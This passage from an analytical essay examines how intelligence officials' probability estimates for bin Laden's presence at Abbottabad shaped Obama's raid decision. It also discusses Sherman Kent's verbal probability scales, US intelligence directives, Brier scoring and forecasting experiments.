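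Obama's "55-45" on *60 Minutes* also suggests a rough estimate, since he would have had little reason to move away from an even split if he meant only that nobody knew. But he explained the figure by saying that nobody could be definite, which is very close to Kay and King's reading. In the same interview, Newsday reported, he said that "a good chance" of badly disabling al-Qaeda was worth the political risks and the danger to the troops. He was judging the odds and the stakes together, though he gave no number for either. Mal Warwick on Books reads the "fifty-fifty call" in Obama's memoir as the chance that the tall man in the courtyard was bin Laden.

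Obama was probably using the numbers loosely, to mean that the odds were not far from even and that he had to be prepared to find, as he put it, a "prince from Dubai." Panetta and Morell seem to have felt much the same. Bergen says that an hour before the operation they agreed that they wouldn't be surprised whether bin Laden was there or not. If this is what Obama meant, Kay and King come closer to his meaning. Friedman and Zeckhauser are still right that "fifty-fifty" left out information, because most of his advisers thought bin Laden was considerably more likely to be there than not.

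### Would 69 percent have changed the decision?

Suppose that finding bin Laden brings a gain G, raiding a house without him brings a loss L, and doing nothing counts as zero. If p is the probability that he is there, the expected value of a raid is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L).

| Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Expected value at 50% | Expected value at 69% |
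|---|---|---|---|
| L is half of G | 33% | +0.25G | +0.535G |
| L is one and a half times G | 60% | −0.25G | +0.225G |
| L is three times G | 75% | −1.00G | −0.24G |

The raid is worthwhile under both estimates in the first row and under neither in the last. In the middle row, it is worthwhile at 69 percent but not at 50. More generally, the choice between 50 and 69 percent changes the decision only if the loss is between 1 and about 2.2 times the gain, since 0.69/0.31 is about 2.2.

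If Obama believed the probability was 50 percent and followed this rule when he ordered the raid, he must have thought that finding bin Laden would do more good than missing him would do harm. An estimate of 69 percent would only have strengthened the case. On this model, the only mistake that too low an estimate can cause is not ordering a worthwhile raid. A president who feared failure more, for example, might have called off the mission at 50 percent and gone ahead at 69.

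The model assumes that the raid succeeds whenever bin Laden is there. Suppose instead that the raid has a one-in-five chance of failing even when he is there, that such a failure also brings the loss L, and that L equals G. The expected value if he is there falls from G to 0.8G − 0.2G = 0.6G, and the probability needed for a raid rises from 50 percent to 1/1.6, or 62.5 percent. The raid is then justified at an estimate of 69 percent but not at 50. Obama's advisers had this kind of failure in mind, because they remembered the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, in which eight US servicemen died. Bergen says Obama had complete confidence in the operation, but one of the helicopters lost lift over the compound and came down against a wall.

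Obama had options besides raiding the compound or doing nothing. On the Charles Schwab podcast, Bergen lists a B-52 bombing raid, a strike by an experimental drone, a joint operation with Pakistan, and gathering more intelligence. Bombing would have kept the SEALs out of Pakistan but might have killed bystanders and left no proof of who had been inside. The drone was untried in this sort of operation, and Pakistani involvement might have alerted bin Laden. A full analysis would assign gains and losses to each option, and might also show that the choice between 50 and 69 percent mattered in a way the simple model leaves out. The more Obama doubted that bin Laden was there, the more he had to gain from sending people who could check, so his low estimate may have made a ground raid look better than bombing.

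### A good decision or a good outcome

The SEALs found bin Laden, and most Americans thought Obama had chosen well. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that the confusion did not prevent a favorable outcome and that the episode is less urgent than the failures over September 11 and Iraq, but they argue that a good outcome does not prove the intelligence agencies' process was sound. They cite Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, who calls a decision good if it is consistent with the alternatives people see, the information they have, and their preferences. By this definition, a decision can be good or poor regardless of how it turns out.

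Tetlock and Gardner draw the same distinction using *Zero Dark Thirty*, whose heroine says she is 100 percent certain that bin Laden is in the compound. Knowt's notes describe her as right but unreasonable, because nobody had ruled out that the man there was a drug trafficker or another terrorist. If the agencies had put the chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at 60 or 70 percent, they would have been wrong but reasonable. Edge's *Office For Anticipating Surprise*, a press account of Tetlock's work, suggests that Obama may have had "luck on a historic scale." The stakes were historic, but winning a bet at even odds or better does not take extraordinary luck.

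By Howard's standard, Obama did fairly well. He compared several options and judged the prize worth the risks. His use of the advisers' estimates was the weakest part of his reasoning, though it probably did not change his decision to act. Preparation explains some of what might look like luck. The original plan had fewer backup helicopters and men. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Bergen that Obama had insisted on a force large enough to get everyone out. When the helicopter went down, a reserve force came in.

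## Whether numbers serve better than words

Obama's advisers departed from the intelligence agencies' usual practice when they gave him estimates of 40, 60 and 95 percent. The agencies' formal papers expressed likelihood in words such as "likely" and "remote," and the rules still require words. Officials and scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether using words is wise. Some experimental evidence now exists, but little of it concerns a leader who hears several conflicting numbers.

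### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a paper giving the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility." Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed to the wording. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed, as had his colleagues, that the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

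Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give phrases of probability fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided the evidence in intelligence work could not justify such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five phrases: "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take about 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). The bands leave gaps, so no phrase covers 15 or 61 percent.

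Kent kept the word "possible" for matters on which nobody could give odds, and he forbade writers to strengthen it with adjectives like "serious." This partly supports Kay and King, who doubt that one-off questions have useful probabilities. But Kent would probably have thought that analysts could give odds on the Abbottabad compound. In one of his examples, an analyst calls a newly photographed airfield "almost certainly" military because only military planes are parked there and the support buildings look like those at known bases. Kent puts the odds at about 90 percent, even though the evidence is circumstantial. The CIA had the same kind of evidence about bin Laden's house, but less of it.

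Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it, and he gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's report on a CIA survey from the same period, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines, but it later dropped the experiment.

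### The rules in 2011 and today

After the failures over September 11 and Iraq, a 2004 law required the agencies to check that their papers properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, followed in June 2007 and was still in force at the time of the raid. It required analysts to state their confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define confidence levels or attach percentages to words.

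The best-known example of the practice is the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of Iran's nuclear program. It ranked seven terms by likelihood, without percentages: remote, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, probably or likely, very likely, and almost certainly. Like Kent, the council reserved certain words, in its case "might" and "may," for when analysts could not judge the likelihood. High confidence generally meant good information or a question that allowed a solid answer, and low confidence meant questionable or fragmentary information.

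The scales for probability and confidence were awkward to use together. In one passage the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. "Low confidence" was supposed to describe the evidence, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the import was less than probable. High confidence also did not guarantee that a judgment was correct. In 2005 the agencies said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and in 2007 they said with high confidence that it had halted its weapons program in fall 2003.

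In January 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, added percentages to its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015). To express likelihood, analysts must choose a term from one of two lists, and they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The table shows where the Abbottabad estimates would fall.

| Terms in Directive 203 | Band | Abbottabad estimates in the band |
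|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | none |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | 20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | 20, 30 and 40% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Obama's 50 and 55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Obama's 55%; 60 and 80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | 80, 90 and 95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | 95% |

Some estimates appear twice because neighboring bands share an endpoint, and the directive does not explain which term to use there.

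The U.S. Intelligence Community lists one later revision, in June 2023, and none in 2025 or 2026. The amendments since 2015 deal with annual training and the official who hears complaints about analysis, and do not change the scale. Britain also uses a standard set of terms, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) calls the Probability Yardstick.

These documents do not support Kay and King's claim that Obama heard so many percentages because reforms after Iraq required analysts to quantify their confidence. The reforms required analysts to express confidence, but "high," "moderate" or "low" was enough, and even the 2015 directive requires words for likelihood. That directive also covers only written products, so it would not have stopped anyone from giving a number in a meeting. Panetta had been polling his officers around the table, and Obama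 had asked his advisers to be as clear as they could, which probably explains the percentages. Kay and King are right that Iraq made officials think harder about confidence. Morell later wrote, in a passage Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, that the analysts' biggest mistake over Iraq was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

### What words can do

Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians," and admitted that "poets" was not a compliment. One opponent accused him of giving language "a bogus precision." The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well," which let a writer hint at odds that the evidence could not support if they were stated outright. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully it was written. Kent deplored this but accepted that it was true.

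Critics of percentages today similarly object that a figure like 60 percent looks like a measurement, while a word is obviously vague. A president might see a real difference between 60 and 65, or remember the number and forget the warnings that came with it. McRaven seems to have done something like this with the red team's 40 percent. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, argues for a shared vocabulary that analysts use carefully and consistently, so one can favor words without defending the confusion of 1951.

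Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that leaders misread probabilities, but they reply that vague language also encourages mistakes and that leaders can learn to use numbers. Their main objection is that a verbal scale is already a set of numbers, because each term's range implies its midpoint. Seven terms therefore amount to seven numbers, which under the 2015 bands would be 3, 12.5, 32.5, 50, 67.5, 87.5 and 97 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that the agencies would accept a rule limiting analysts to seven numbers.

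Words lose the most precision when they describe rare disasters. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 percent, its midpoint is 5 percent, which greatly exaggerates the chance that, say, North Korea will launch a nuclear attack in the near future. A president who reads the word cannot know whether a danger is one in ten or one in a million. The 2015 directive narrowed "remote" to between 1 and 5 percent, which left no term for a chance of one in a million.

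That argument is strong for nuclear attacks but much weaker for Abbottabad, where nobody's estimate was below 20 percent. An adviser who said "likely" to a president who knew the 2015 scale would have conveyed about 67.5 percent, close to the 69 percent that Friedman and Zeckhauser get by averaging. But the scale would have hidden the difference between Morell's 60 percent and the larger group's 80 percent, since both could be called "likely." A president who needed a 75 percent chance before ordering a raid would have wanted to know which estimate was right.

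Leaders can give too much weight to words as well as numbers. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons program, but his officers could not find the rest of the program, so he offered that judgment only "with low confidence." According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, who cite Hayden's memoir, Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat and that low confidence made a strike hard to justify. He decided against one. Bush gave more weight to the label, which described the evidence, than to Hayden's near-certainty, and perhaps he was right to, since a government that bombs another country needs reasons it can defend.

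Words would not have removed the disagreement among Obama's advisers either. He would have heard "unlikely," "likely" and "very likely" instead of 40, 60 and 95 percent. Obama at least knew that his advisers disagreed, whereas readers of a written estimate can easily overlook the dissents recorded in it. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes how the 2002 estimate on Iraq gave 42 paragraphs to the case that Saddam Hussein had weapons programs, followed by a two-paragraph box of doubts about the nuclear part.

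### Scoring the estimates

Bin Laden's presence in the house does not by itself prove that the lead analyst, "John," was the best judge and the red team the worst. Forecasting researchers would compare their estimates using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

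The table also gives the scores if the house were empty, and each person's average score over many similar cases if the suspect were there in 60 or 80 percent of them.

| Estimate | Bin Laden there | Bin Laden not there | Average if 60 in 100 are there | Average if 80 in 100 are there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
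| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Judged by the raid alone, John's 95 percent was easily the best of the five estimates. But if such cases come true 60 times in 100, it has the worst average score of the five, and Morell's 60 percent has the best. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time, which nobody can check with a single case.

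Finding bin Laden in Abbottabad is weak evidence for John's estimate of 95 percent over Morell's 60 percent. Suppose you had trusted the two equally before the raid, as rival claims about how often cases like this come true. Finding him was about 1.6 times (0.95/0.60) as likely under John's claim, so your trust in John's figure should rise from 50 to about 61 percent. You would need many such cases to be sure which figure was better.

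Counting hits and misses would be worse still. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticize the common idea that analysts should try to improve their "batting average," because an analyst who believes something is 60 percent likely does best on that measure by claiming it is certain. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same analyst expects 0.24 for saying 60 percent and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

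### Evidence from officials and forecasters

Experiments suggest that numerical probabilities make decision makers more cautious, contrary to the fear that numbers will make leaders reckless. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This doesn't show that they chose better, since caution can also be a mistake. The experiments compared precise assessments with vague ones, so they also don't show how a leader handles several precise assessments that conflict.

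The same researchers found that using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, and that the effect was strongest among the poorer performers. This finding bears more directly on Abbottabad because it is a reason to distrust the highest estimates. It is also consistent with the overconfidence Friedman found among officials in his 2025 survey. Feedback may help. At a talk that Hamilton College reported, Friedman said that 85 percent of people initially do worse than if they had guessed by coin flip, which presumably means answering 50 percent every time, but that they improve once they see their results.

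Friedman also said at Hamilton that rounding probabilities causes a statistically significant loss of precision. In a 2018 paper, he, Mellers, Tetlock and two others tested this by rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to verbal categories and measuring the lost accuracy. If your belief is well calibrated, reporting a different number raises your expected Brier score, a measure of error, by the square of the difference. Rounding 69 percent to 67.5, the midpoint of "likely," adds about 0.0002. Saying "fifty-fifty" instead adds 0.036, about 160 times as much. Rounding 80 percent down to 67.5 adds only 0.016. Such losses accumulate over thousands of forecasts, but for Obama the choice of word mattered far more than the width of the range each word covers.

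The Brier score is also a poor measure of accuracy for the rare disasters that concern Friedman and Zeckhauser. An analyst who reports a one-in-a-million danger as 3 percent has overstated it by a factor of 30,000, yet the expected penalty is only 0.0009. A tournament scored this way could show almost no harm from the word "remote" even if the word seriously misled a president.

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts that the official labels combine: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how responsive the estimate is to new information. In their National War College experiment, each part separately affected how people judged a proposed action. In a second experiment, inexperienced forecasters recruited online could also distinguish the three when making political predictions. This is good evidence that Obama could have followed a briefing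 that described the disagreement separately from the probability. However, the War College professionals read about disagreement in a written scenario and did not hear their own advisers argue.

The closest test of how a spread of numbers affects a listener comes from the first year of the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe. They randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast alone, others to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and others to discuss the questions in teams of up to 25. Some in each group also had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which included advice to average several estimates. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed. The scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and a constant forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

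| Group | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Saw the spread of others' forecasts | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Worked in a team | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Overall, people who saw the spread of forecasts were more accurate than people who saw no forecasts, so conflicting numbers did not generally confuse them. But in that last week, seeing the spread helped trained forecasters a good deal and untrained ones hardly at all. The groups averaged only about 177 people, so some of this difference may be chance. If the difference is real, it fits Obama's complaint fairly well, because nobody had prepared him to combine the figures he heard. His situation was not the same as the volunteers', though, since they had weeks to revise their answers and little depended on them.

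Teams did best in both columns, and team members who commented more tended to be more accurate. Members could ask why someone had said 40 percent and change their minds if the reason was good. Obama also asked Morell why the estimates differed, but Morell talked about the analysts' careers rather than the compound.
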